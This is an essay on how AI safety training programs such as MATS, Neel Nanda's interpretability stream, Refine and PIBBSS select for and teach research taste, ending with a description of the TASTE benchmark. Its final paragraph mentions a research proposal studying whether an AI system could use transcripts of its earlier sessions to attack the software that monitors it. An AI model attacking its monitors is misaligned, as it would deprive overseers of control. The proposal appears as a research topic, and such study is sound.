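The AUC for being ranked was 0.634, with an interval from 0.570 to 0.694. If mentors ranked one applicant and not another, the one they ranked had the higher taste score a little under two times in three. For the coding test, among a larger group of 676 applicants, the figure was 0.606, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*

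MATS also uses a language model to mark every applicant's materials on this track against a rubric and produce a composite score. Research skills make up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Among people who took the taste test, the composite predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.624, about the same as the test, but the correlation between the two scores was only 0.03.

This result fits Young's suspicion that taste is separate from proficiency. The test predicted ranking but agreed little with the composite, which suggests that it measures something different. Using both scores together raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669, although the interval for the improvement just includes zero. Most of these applicants had needed a high composite to get that far, so range restriction could be hiding some agreement between the scores.

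A more serious problem is that mentors may have ranked people partly by their taste scores. Streams that asked for a test presumably looked at the results, and the author thinks they did, because they passed over most of the people MATS had flagged for cheating, whose scores were high. If mentors used the scores, the scores would predict their choices even if the test had nothing to do with taste.

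A test can predict who gets selected without predicting how well they do research. The coding test predicted admission to earlier cohorts better than the taste test predicted ranking, but it had no visible relation to how mentors rated fellows' work. Nobody could check the taste test the same way in May 2026, because the tenth cohort had just started and had no ratings. Until someone does, the taste test shows only that MATS can measure something mentors like, or at least pay attention to.

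On average, the 24 people MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well as those with the top grade. MATS may have become suspicious of some of them because their scores were high. Even so, a language model could apparently write an answer that earned top marks, so applicants can score well without having what the marking scheme rewards. People may be able to learn it from text.

The exercise also misses much of research taste. An applicant who can list the weaknesses of someone else's plan in an afternoon may never have had a good plan of her own, and the exercise does not test whether she would abandon one after six weeks of poor results. A new version could ask her to propose the next experiment and then give her its results, which would test how she changes her mind as well as how she criticises.

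### What a mentor's rating measures

A comparison between tests and ratings can only be as informative as the ratings. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis to find the single number per fellow that captures the most variation in the four ratings. In cohorts six to nine, that number captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% of the variation, compared with about 25% if the ratings had been unrelated. The cohorts' percentages correspond to an average correlation between ratings of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, and all four qualities contribute about equally to the number.

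The author attributes this to the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of somebody influences every specific judgment. For example, a mentor who has barely discussed AI safety with her fellow still has to score his knowledge of it, and she gives him an 8 because she thinks he's great overall.

But some people really are good at most things. In *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) used 90 years of studies of ordinary jobs to separate halo from real ability. Halo inflated the correlations between a supervisor's ratings by 33%. After they corrected for halo and three other sources of error, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance. So mentors may be right that the fellow with the best experiments usually also knows the most about the field.

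It is hard to tell from the ratings which skill a fellow has gained. If MATS changed its program and ratings for research execution rose by half a point, fellows might be running better experiments, or mentors might like them more. None of the four rated qualities is called taste, although mentors did rate taste separately in winter 2023-24. A fellow's judgment about what to study next presumably affects her execution rating, as do her code, her stamina and how promptly she answers messages.

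Mentors do seem to make some distinctions. The figures for coding and mission alignment differ, which suggests that mentors don't treat commitment and execution as the same thing. A second number, independent of the first, also accounts for another 21% to 23% of the variation in every cohort. The author doesn't say what it represents, which is sensible with only about 100 fellows in each cohort.

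The average rating also barely changes from one cohort to the next. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* puts it between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten for cohorts six to nine, even though MATS added a central review of applications for the ninth. The author infers that the pool of applicants limits quality more than the selection process does. But mentors may give about 7 to the kind of fellow they have come to expect, in which case the ratings wouldn't rise even if every cohort were better than the last.

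Applications predict these ratings poorly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application features explain less than 25% of the variance in every cohort, but its table gives 8% for the seventh cohort, 34% for the eighth and 26% for the ninth. These figures are probably too high, because a model with many predictors and few people will fit some of the noise. With 67 fellows, seven columns of random numbers would explain about 11% of the variance.

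References don't help much in predicting mentor evaluations. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* shows that in the ninth cohort, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 and the others 7.31, but knowing whether a fellow had such a referee added nothing to the scores MATS's reviewers had already given. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. Selection could also produce that gap, if a letter from a machine learning professor got some people in despite weaknesses elsewhere.

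MATS could make the ratings more useful by asking mentors about specific events instead of a fellow's qualities. For example, it could ask whether the fellow dropped a failing line of work before the mentor suggested it, and how many of the experiments in the final write-up were the fellow's idea. A mentor who thinks highly of a fellow can still answer these questions generously, but it's harder to credit the fellow with something that didn't happen.

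## Neel Nanda's attempt to teach research taste explicitly

For Neel Nanda, research taste includes judging whether to drop a failing line of work before a mentor suggests it. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and runs a large stream at MATS, where he has worked with about 60 fellows, according to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's page on his stream. In 2025 he wrote at length about how people learn research judgment, partly for readers who have no mentor. His case therefore gives some idea of how much of their judgment mentors can put in writing.

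### Taste as a series of decisions

Many researchers use "taste" to mean only picking good problems, but Nanda uses the word more broadly.

Taste, in Nanda's sense, includes both the choice of topic and the decisions that follow. The researcher who finds that a chatbot backs down on history questions but hardly ever on arithmetic first has to decide whether the gap is a real lead or an accident of the questions she wrote. If she follows it up, she needs an experiment that separates the possible explanations. The chatbot might be less confident in its history answers, or it might keep its arithmetic answers because it can redo the calculation. She could compare history and arithmetic questions that it gets right equally often when nobody objects. Then she has to decide which claim her evidence supports and whether anyone will care about it.

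Nanda uses such a broad definition because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, so that improving at one kind of decision often helps with the others. He offers only his experience in support. If he's right, teaching people to design experiments should gradually make them better at choosing problems too. Otherwise, they could become very good at designing experiments and still work on questions that nobody needs answered.

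Nanda divides research taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a waste of time. A conceptual framework is knowledge of the field that a researcher can reason with explicitly, such as how information moves through a transformer. The strategic picture covers what people have already tried and which results would matter. Conviction keeps a researcher going when early results are bad.

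Nanda thinks people can learn the framework and the strategic picture fairly directly, from papers, teaching materials and conversations with experts. He thinks conviction is more a matter of personality. That leaves intuition as the hard part, and he compares it to a neural network that starts out poor and improves with examples. His view is close to Herbert Simon's in the old dispute about whether finding problems is a separate skill. Simon thought people learned to find problems much as they learn chess.

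People also tend to develop conviction in their ideas too early. Nanda often mentors people who are very attached to a flawed idea and don't take criticism of it well, and he finds that watching a few exciting ideas fail helps them a lot.

### Counting the corrections

Nanda says research taste takes so long to learn because feedback on it is slow. If a learner's code crashes, she finds out in minutes. If her experiment can't distinguish between two explanations, she will often find out within hours or days. If she chose a poor problem, she may not find out for months.

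Suppose a fellow has ten weeks of five eight-hour days, makes one decision of each kind at a time, and discovers her mistakes at these speeds:

| Decision | Time until she finds out | Corrections in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How to write or fix a piece of code | 2 hours | 200 |
| How to design an experiment | 2 days | 25 |
| Whether to continue in a direction | 2 weeks | 5 |
| Which problem to work on | 4 months | 0 |

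The exact speeds are invented, but they fit the ranges Nanda gives. At one correction every four months, she would need more than eight years to get as many corrections on her choice of problem as she got on her experiments in ten weeks.

Corrections on problem choice are also harder to interpret. When a researcher's four-month project fails, she may have chosen a bad problem, worked on it badly or had bad luck. Nanda advises researchers to write down what they expect from a decision and why, and to work out afterwards what went wrong. A researcher who does this could learn a good deal from one failure, so the number of corrections she gets slightly understates how much she can learn.

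His other remedy is to shorten the projects. He tells newcomers to interpretability to start with throwaway projects of one to five days, then move to sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project after each sprint unless it is going very well. Ten weeks of sprints would give a learner five to ten choices of problem to learn from. But from a two-week sprint she mainly learns whether a problem gives results in two weeks. She could become excellent at finding such problems and still be a poor judge of bigger ones. One MATS mentor made a similar complaint when he called most fellows' projects shallow.

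Nanda also tells beginners not to worry about taste at first. He advises them to practise skills with quick feedback and to get their problems from a mentor or by extending a published paper. Extending a paper needs no mentor, so somebody restarting an abandoned agenda could also start that way, at least until the obvious extensions ran out.

### What fellows decide in Nanda's stream

Nanda selects people by having them do research. In his 2025 call for the following winter's program, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they choose, plus up to two more hours writing a summary. They may use language models as much as they like. He looks for clear writing, technical skill, scepticism and taste, and his ideal application teaches him something new. Nanda's applicants have to choose a research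 direction and investigate it, whereas MATS's own taste test has people evaluate a hypothetical one.

The task tests problem selection only in part, because Nanda gives applicants a long list of problems that interest him and says he will be more excited about applications that match his interests.

About 32 people go on to a paid, online exploration phase that lasts five weeks. Nanda's plan for 2023-24 set aside shares of the early weeks for pair programming, solo coding and reading. In the 2025 version, participants decide how to spend the first three weeks, which are part-time. They can attend talks, read papers or try research projects lasting a few days, and they need to find a partner. Each pair then does a full-time, two-week research sprint. Nanda warns that this freedom works very well for some people and poorly for others, since he is only one person and there are more than 30 participants.

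He chooses about eight people, mostly based on their sprints, for a 12-week research phase in which each pair writes a paper. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same two phases and roughly the same numbers for the next round.

During the research phase, Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and gives some help over Slack. The meetings total 18 hours, while two people working 40-hour weeks would put in 960. Nanda thinks this can work because using research taste takes very little time, even though acquiring it takes a long time. He may see in ten minutes that an experiment can't settle the question, when the pair might otherwise have spent three weeks on it. He describes his main role as lending fellows his taste while helping them develop their own, including in choosing a good problem and knowing when to give up on one.

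However, Nanda can make it harder for a pair to develop their own taste when he guides them with his. If he talks them out of a bad problem in the first week, they will probably write a better paper, but they will miss the experience of finding out for themselves in the eighth week that the problem was bad. Their work on the application and in the sprint is better evidence of their own taste than the paper is, but they do it before most of his supervision.

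### Papers and careers

Nanda himself reported most of the published results of his mentoring. In his 2025 call, he wrote that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, as well as 15 papers at top conferences. He said seven former fellows were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. He also wrote that the typical fellow publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a top machine learning venue, and that all recent fellows had done so. These claims are compatible, since the 15 conference papers would account for 30 of the 50 people if each had two first authors and nobody appeared twice.

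The most encouraging figure is from MATS's eighth cohort, where five of Nanda's eight fellows had minimal interpretability experience before the program, and he thought they were doing fantastically. He believes that taste from other fields often transfers badly, so they may not have arrived with much that was useful. But they had also just outperformed most other participants in a research sprint, so they weren't a random sample of beginners.

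Other fellows needed less teaching. Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels each had several good interpretability papers when they joined the stream. Conmy now leads a team under Nanda at DeepMind. Nanda told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had persuaded Engels to leave a PhD early and join his team. By Nanda's account, both men say that he still added a fair amount of value. Joseph Bloom is a more independent example, since he doesn't work for Nanda. Nanda mentored him in the fifth cohort, and he is now Head of Model Transparency at the AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

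The cut from 32 people to eight could provide a comparison group of people who narrowly missed the research phase. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would now be difficult because many of those who miss out also get help. In the eighth cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped between eight and ten write papers based on their sprints. If that round was the usual size, at least a third of the people he turned down still wrote a paper with his help. Conmy, who now has his own stream, also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take (MATS, *Arthur Conmy*). This suggests that a promising sprint and some help with the writing are often enough for a paper, which makes papers a poor measure of what the 12 weeks add.

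Nanda reports that the median participant rates the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. That is a high rating given that most participants don't get a place in the next phase, but it measures satisfaction rather than skill.

Repeating his application task after the research phase could give a much better measurement. Fellows could spend another 20 hours on a new problem, again without his help, and someone who didn't know which write-up came first could mark both. Fellows would do better the second time partly because they knew more about interpretability, so the marker would have to score their choice of problem separately.

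### Getting feedback more cheaply

Few newcomers can have a mentor like Nanda. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors, so exercises that take less of a mentor's time, or none, would be useful.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, collected five exercises in a rough note, *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). In the first, the learner lists research ideas and a mentor rates each from 1 to 10. The learner thinks over the ratings, then discusses with the mentor any she still disagrees with. She might get 20 ratings in an hour, whereas 20 four-month projects would take her nearly seven years. Olah admits that the mentor's ratings are only a quick proxy for trying the ideas.

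Nanda has a similar exercise for everyday decisions. The learner predicts her mentor's answer, and the reasons for it, before asking whether to run experiment A or B. If she is wrong, she tries to find out what the mentor knew or noticed that she didn't. She then restates the mentor's argument in her own words and asks what she has missed. Nanda considers this kind of restating one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

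The methods differ in where the correction comes from, and in whether someone working alone could use them:

| Exercise | Where the correction comes from | Possible alone? |
|---|---|---|
| List ideas and have them rated | A mentor's opinion | No |
| Predict a mentor's advice | The mentor's answer and reasons | No |
| Interview researchers about how they choose problems | Comparison with their reasons | No |
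| See what happens when others try an idea you have had | Their results | Yes, if the field is active |
| Read the history of science and ask why some people saw what others missed | Hindsight | Yes |
| Look for mistakes in your own community's taste | Your own reasoning and the views of rival schools | Partly |
| Predict a paper's results before reading them | The published results | Yes |
| Predict the results of your own experiments | The experiments | Yes |

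Predicting published results is the most promising of these for someone with only a pile of old papers. She reads the question and the method, writes down what she expects, and then looks at the results. Nanda suggests predicting the methods and limitations too, but he warns that papers are a biased sample because failures often go unpublished. If 90% of published experiments worked, a reader who always predicted success would be right 90% of the time without learning anything about which ideas fail. Published results also don't show her whether the question was worth asking. She could practice judging that by reading an agenda's papers in chronological order and guessing which ones later researchers would build on, though researchers sometimes build on work because it is fashionable.

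No one seems to have published measurements of whether any of these exercises improves research taste. Olah thinks that doing things like this helped improve his own taste and that the exercises helped the occasional person he mentored, but he tells readers to treat the exercises with caution. Nanda's recommendations also rest on his own experience.

The closest evidence comes from other fields. *Developing taste*, an essay by a researcher who supervises students, cites studies in which people learned to judge work by comparing examples or assessing their peers, including one in which they learned to spot fractures in X-rays. Its author would like to test the hypothesis that judging dozens of ideas builds research taste faster than producing a few. X-rays are easier to teach from than research ideas because a teacher can find out whether a bone is broken, while nobody has a comparable set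 of research ideas with correct ratings.

The same essay cites a study in which students evaluating AI-written solutions often noticed that something was wrong but rarely worked out the correct principle. Rating exercises could have the same weakness, since someone who can tell that an idea deserves a 3 may not know how to turn it into an 8.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah called the rating exercise probably the most useful on his list for developing taste, but it still needs a mentor to do the rating. For technique, he recommended pair programming because it passes on a lot that people find hard to communicate in other ways. ARENA's participants said much the same about their partners, which suggests that coding doesn't depend entirely on written knowledge either.

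### Better judgment or the mentor's preferences?

A learner who gets better at predicting her mentor's ratings has learned what her mentor likes, but she may have learned nothing else. She scores equally well on the exercise whether she rates a certain kind of project highly because it tends to work or because her mentor happens to enjoy it.

Getting more ratings from a mentor reduces random error but not consistent bias. Suppose his ratings are off by about 2 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the learner averages his ratings of 16 ideas that use a certain method, the errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 2 / √16, or half a point. But if he is fond of that method and overrates every idea that uses it by 2 points, her average will be 2 points too high however many ideas she shows him.

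This problem arises in practice, because Nanda's own views have changed. He used to be very excited about reverse-engineering neural networks completely, but has become more pessimistic about it since the middle of 2024. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how his team moved to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and checking its progress on tasks with measurable results. He now describes some lines of research he took part in as fads. A fellow who had learned to predict his ratings perfectly in 2023 would have got many wrong two years later.

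Some researchers conclude from cases like this that people should distrust their mentors' advice. In a reply included in Olah's note, Christian Szegedy, another machine learning researcher, said he thought most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors and most of his best work came from ideas everyone had dismissed. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and got nowhere are less likely to be giving advice themselves. Sergey Gorbunov went further and told junior researchers not to listen to their advisers at all, then conceded that they could ignore his advice too.

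A better reply to the objection is that the learner should copy her mentor's reasons and then test them. Nanda tells researchers to compare any new method with the simplest alternative that might do the job. A fellow with this habit can apply it to her mentor's favourite technique, and may see its limits before he does. Olah suggests that a learner who disagrees with a rating can run the experiment, and in his fifth exercise he asks her where her own community may be wrong. Doing without a mentor's taste is also not very attractive, because a beginner has preferences of her own and has had even less chance to find out which are mistaken.

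This reply works well for designing experiments. If a fellow and her mentor disagree about whether a control is necessary, she can run it and find out within days. The reply is much weaker for choosing an agenda, because a short sprint can show that a direction is workable but rarely that it matters. She relied on her mentor's opinion because the results would take years, and she can't use them to check whether he was right until then.

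Nanda told Wiblin that the field still needs people who can set new agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn this than a job in industry, because students can do whatever they want and nobody can really stop them. He thought that spending a while "thrown into the wilderness" can be one of the best ways to learn it. The most successful students of future prizewinners had also worked on topics of their own. If that is how people learn to start an agenda, a program that wants to produce such people may have to give them less direction and accept that more of their projects will fail.

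## Refine and PIBBSS: programs for new conceptual research

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran Refine, a three-month incubator that gave newcomers some of the freedom Nanda recommends. It was for conceptual alignment research, which means clarifying the problem and proposing ways to solve it, rather than running experiments. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, hoped that participants would develop agendas radically different from the existing ones.

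Most routes into conceptual research at the time meant working under someone who already did it. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Shimi argued that newcomers trained this way absorb their mentor's view of the problem and then find it hard to try anything very different. Young guessed that students acquire taste in much the same way, but Shimi saw this influence as a drawback. Beginners without a mentor, however, could get hardly anyone to comment on their ideas. Shimi therefore planned to use generalist mentors, who would understand the problem well enough to criticise almost any approach without pushing their own, although Shimi was the only generalist in the first cohort.

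### Ten weeks of ideas

Refine ran from August to October 2022 with five participants. Shimi looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for good startup founders. His second criterion was access to unusual ideas, and his third was an understanding of alignment. Two of the five already had close contact with the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

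The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and the question of how alignment researchers can know anything about systems that don't exist yet. For the other ten weeks, each participant repeatedly developed an idea and discussed it with Shimi, who looked at what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If they saw a clear way to improve the idea, the participant pursued the questions the discussion had raised. Otherwise, the participant wrote it up and started on another.

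Shimi's reply to a reader of the announcement is a small example of this kind of feedback. The reader had suggested penalising an AI system for acquiring more computing power than it started with. Shimi asked how anyone could enforce the limit on a system much cleverer than themselves. He also asked how high the limit should be, since the system would lose out to unrestricted rivals if it were too low, and it might not protect anybody if it were too high. Even if each task had a safe amount, somebody would have to work out what it was.

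A beginner could write down the second question and reuse it, because many proposals make a system safer by making it weaker. A list of such questions would be useful to leave for someone restarting an agenda. But whoever used the list would still need to notice which question a new proposal fails to answer, and the list might not cover the proposal's worst fault.

### None out of five

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that, by Shimi's count, none of the five participants had met the target a few weeks after the program. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in building up the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

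The other results were much better. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said that Refine was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end, though there was also negative feedback. Some participants had already been working on alignment before they came. Five established researchers, including Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, had agreed beforehand to assess at least some of the work. The retrospective doesn't include their individual verdicts, which would have been better evidence than Shimi's summary.

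Refine also had too few participants to conclude much from the fact that none of the five started a radically new agenda. A program that gave each participant a 20% chance of doing so would be a remarkable success, but about a third of its five-person cohorts would still produce no such agenda (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). At the usual 95% confidence level, Refine's result rules out only success rates above about 45%.

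### Teaching, selection, time and money

Shimi blamed the lack of variety partly on having advertised on websites and in chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, communities that already supplied much of the field. He thought he could never have found a linguist or a sociologist that way. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for four traits: wanting to start conceptual research immediately, coping with the strains of independent work, generating ideas, and changing one's mind after mistakes. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of them.

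These are failures of selection. But if a program has to admit people who can already generate ideas, its organiser presumably doesn't expect to teach that in three months.

Shimi also criticized his own teaching. Participants had mostly discussed two of his frameworks and received comments on their ideas. He now wanted more explicit exercises, such as mapping out how a piece of research could lead to a solution, and he wanted participants to spend the early weeks finding as many holes as possible in existing accounts of alignment. He also wanted a quick tour of current research. He thought participants with that background would have needed much less help making their ideas relevant to alignment.

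After running a program based on free exploration, Shimi wanted its beginning to be more like a course. Other teachers could write and reuse most of what he proposed, and the hole-finding exercise resembles asking students what is wrong with CliqueBot. The program had no second cohort in which to try his proposals.

Time may have mattered more than teaching or selection. Kidd (2024), in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, suggested that the ideal training for people who create new approaches lasts 12 to 24 months. Refine's participants had ten weeks for their own ideas, and Shimi scored them almost as soon as they finished. The participant who was still developing an idea might have turned it into an agenda within a year, or dropped it.

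The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Refine, and participants received a stipend, travel and housing, so lack of money explains little of what happened during the program. Shimi also ended it for non-financial reasons. He thought that running it properly would take more effort, that MATS was training conceptual researchers well, and that his own research on how to approach alignment was more neglected. He had also come to suspect that training people to find new directions merely passed on to them the hard question of what to do about alignment.

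His confidence in MATS is a little surprising, because MATS relied on the mentorship he had wanted to avoid. In the discussion of Conjecture's retrospective, an attendee of the 2021–22 MATS pilot recalled it as more open-ended and more interested in diversity than later rounds. Shimi said he had given the MATS organisers some of his ideas, including a basic reading list on the messy history of scientific progress. He expected MATS to miss very different kinds of people, but thought another program might reach them.

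### Biologists, philosophers and a law professor

That program was PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but its fellowship keeps the old name. The fellowship pairs a researcher from another field that studies intelligent or complex behaviour with a mentor who works on alignment. Over about three months, they look for a question that the fellow's knowledge would help answer.

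Gabriel Weil, a law professor, spent his 2023 fellowship studying how courts could make AI developers pay for the risks they create, including risks too large for anyone to insure. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, ran experiments to see whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Both started from a subject they probably knew better than their mentors did, which is unusual for newcomers to alignment.

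The organisers have published reflections on the first three cohorts:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors' views | Organisers' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 8 of 10 found it at least as good a use of their time as the alternative | 6 to 10 fellows made interesting progress on promising research |
| 2023 | 18 | A good use of time overall | Considerably better research output than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 12 | 6 of 8 rated outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher | More work ready for publication than in 2023 |

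PIBBSS chose 20 fellows from 121 applicants for its 2022 cohort. Only four already had technical knowledge of AI risk, and six had hardly come across the subject. The fellows began with a six-week reading group, and by the end the organisers believed that 11 to 15 of them had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. The organisers had done better than expected at introducing the subject to outsiders. BlueDot was also more successful at teaching people about alignment than at teaching them research taste, so readings and discussion seem able to teach knowledge of the field.

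The organisers were less happy that the 2022 fellows had written down so little. Many still had academic careers to think about, which seems to have pushed them towards slow papers instead of quick posts. In 2023, fellows had to submit three reports on their goals, their progress and how their project might fail. *Retrospective* credits these reports with increasing the amount and quality of fellows' output.

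But the 2023 fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average, and the 2024 fellows were more senior still. They may have written better papers because they had already learned to do research during a doctorate. If so, PIBBSS was teaching alignment to people who had already developed good judgment in other fields. That would be valuable, and perhaps quicker than teaching judgment to beginners, but we would learn little from it about whether a three-month program can teach judgment.

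A handful of the 2023 fellows had no mentor, and Nora and Dusan thought this essentially worked well. They allowed it only when the project excited them and the fellow had given enough evidence that they could work independently. Someone with that record might also be able to restart an abandoned research agenda, but the fellows without mentors still had colleagues, retreats and comments from the organisers.

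### Where other fields helped

The 2022 fellows made the steadiest progress on theoretical questions about agents, complex systems and minds. Just over half the projects were in these areas, and the organisers thought about half of those gained real momentum. Projects that tried to apply other disciplines to current machine learning had more mixed results, and their mentors were less excited about them.

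The organisers explain this by saying that theorists in different fields already share much of their vocabulary. A philosopher who studies rational choice can ask almost the same questions about an artificial agent. But an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network learns must first decide what corresponds to a population, because natural selection acts on a population of reproducing organisms, whereas training usually adjusts a single network. If she chooses badly, her analogy could be elegant but useless for prediction.

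The machine learning projects that did well mostly came from fellows who already knew some machine learning. This pattern is weak because only about five projects were on the foundations of machine learning, but it makes sense. A biologist who draws an analogy to machine learning needs to know how training works before she can tell where the analogy fails. In this kind of research, conceptual judgment depends on technical knowledge that a course like ARENA could provide.

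One of the 2023 fellows reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over one-to-one to artificial networks, and that some might not yield anything useful. This is a good thing for a neuroscientist to learn in her first three months, but it would count as no progress in most evaluations of a fellowship.

The theoretical projects may also have looked more successful because their failures are harder to see. A new definition of agency can keep its supporters for years because it is harder to test than an analogy between evolution and training, which someone can compare with a real network. The organisers acknowledged that the theoretical work would mostly help safety indirectly, and they judged momentum only months after the projects began.

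### How soon should a theory meet data?

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, came to share some of this concern. In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, she wrote that she hadn't been entirely happy with the concrete research outputs of its first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories lead nowhere because they lacked feedback loops. She was still optimistic about theory, but wanted theorists to look for ways to make testable predictions about real systems. She also supported giving roughly 10–15% of the fellowship to experimental machine learning.

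Kidd worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability when the field needed somewhere for "weird ideas". Another commenter, Adam Scholl, agreed that the most important new theories had involved evidence somehow, but found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying that they depended on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. He asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them.

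Lucas, one of Ammann's successors, said he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from engaging with the industrial advances around them. He objected mainly to the idea that people must do years of philosophy before testing anything. He and Ammann both accepted that theorists need evidence, but they disagreed about how quickly it has to arrive and how much it has to look like ordinary experimental work. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* 23 years after his voyage ended, so he would have had very little to show after a three-month fellowship.

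This matters for teaching because exercises work by giving quick feedback. If Ammann is right, a theorist who learns to extract a prediction from her idea gets some of the corrections that Nanda's fellows get from their experiments, and a teacher could set exercises in extracting predictions. If Scholl is right about the most important work, people trained this way might drop the ideas that take longest to test.

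Ammann's best example of a theory that matured with PIBBSS's help is computational mechanics, which Adam Shai and his collaborators developed into an alignment agenda. It makes predictions about a network's internal representations that researchers can check in the network itself. Among the published accounts of these programs, this is the clearest case of a program helping a new agenda grow. But Ammann noted that the ideas were already relatively mature, so it is better evidence that programs can support people who have a new framing than that they can teach people to find one.

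According to Iliad's *Announcement*, computational mechanics is now one of the subjects of the Iliad Intensive, which grew out of a research residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS. A framing used by only a few researchers can evidently be turned into a problem sheet within a few years, even if nobody knows how to write exercises that would have led someone to develop it.

### Who would hire them?

Conceptual training may have a thin record because employers have wanted few of the people it tries to produce. When MATS interviewed research teams in 2024, it found little demand for Connectors, the people who create new agendas. The teams mostly wanted Iterators, and employers still did in late 2025.

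Low demand for theorists affects training as well as hiring. A newcomer who sees ten vacancies for experimenters and none for theorists will probably learn to run experiments. Programs also adapt to the mentors and employers they serve. Kidd wrote that MATS was far from ideal for training Connectors, because its main program was short, it chose fellows to suit established mentors rather than for the fellows' own research ideas, and its curriculum mostly taught scientific and engineering skills. He was not surprised that most MATS fellows were Iterators.

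But vacancies are a poor measure of Connectors' value. A team of ten with one agenda may need only one or two people to set its direction and eight to do the experiments. Kidd also observed that successful Connectors usually build organisations, teams or grant programs around themselves. They create jobs more often than they fill existing ones, so employer surveys will tend to miss Connectors.

Bad selection, weak teaching and lack of time are all more plausible explanations for Refine's result than low demand. Its participants had funding and had chosen to work on new ideas, and Shimi judged how original those ideas were before the job market could have made much difference.

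Low demand better explains why so few programs exist. Refine had one cohort with one mentor. PIBBSS's published retrospectives cover 50 fellows, most of them experienced researchers, with no comparison group. AFFINE, a newer retreat where participants tutor each other in finding new framings, has held its first seminar. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether conceptual judgment is nearly impossible to teach or people have made too few serious attempts.

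Some funders do want this kind of training. PIBBSS cut its closing retreat in 2024 to save money, according to its *Retrospective* on that year, but in April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $1,686,290 for the fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). In the call for its first winter cohort, due to begin in Cape Town in November 2026, PIBBSS reported that it had more than 73 alumni and that some had found positions at places including Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and Google.

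The list shows that employers hire PIBBSS alumni, but not what work the alumni are hired to do. A neuroscientist who joins an AI company could be starting a new line of research or running experiments for somebody else's. PIBBSS doesn't seem to have published retrospectives on its 2025 or 2026 cohorts that would distinguish the two.

Longer training would be a fairer test of whether people can learn to create agendas, but it is expensive. In a funding appeal, PIBBSS estimated that an extra fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months, and an affiliate, a researcher on its longer program, about $50,000 for six. At the affiliate rate, the 12 to 24 months that Kidd considers ideal would cost $100,000 to $200,000 per person. A funder could support three to seven summer fellows for the same money and would see results much sooner.

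## The TASTE benchmark: how much research judgment text carries

Language models are trained on far more writing about alignment than any newcomer could read, but they have never worked with a mentor. If papers and forum posts contain enough to teach someone which research is worth doing, a model trained on them should be able to tell a good proposal from a bad one. If it can't, that is some evidence that research taste is missing from the written record. The evidence is indirect, because a person might learn things from a text that a model doesn't.

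Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built the TASTE benchmark to test research judgment, as part of Anthropic's fellowship program for safety researchers. It contains 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored highest of the 19 models they tested, at 60%. Guessing would score 50%, and they estimate that another experienced researcher would score about 77%.

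### Scoring, discussing and scoring again

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues first gave it 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows, and had it work out what question might have led to each one. They kept or wrote 45 such questions. The model then drafted 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering, mostly by the model itself, cut each set of 80 to three. One of the remaining proposals was to study whether seeing transcripts of its own earlier sessions would help an AI system attack the software that monitors it.

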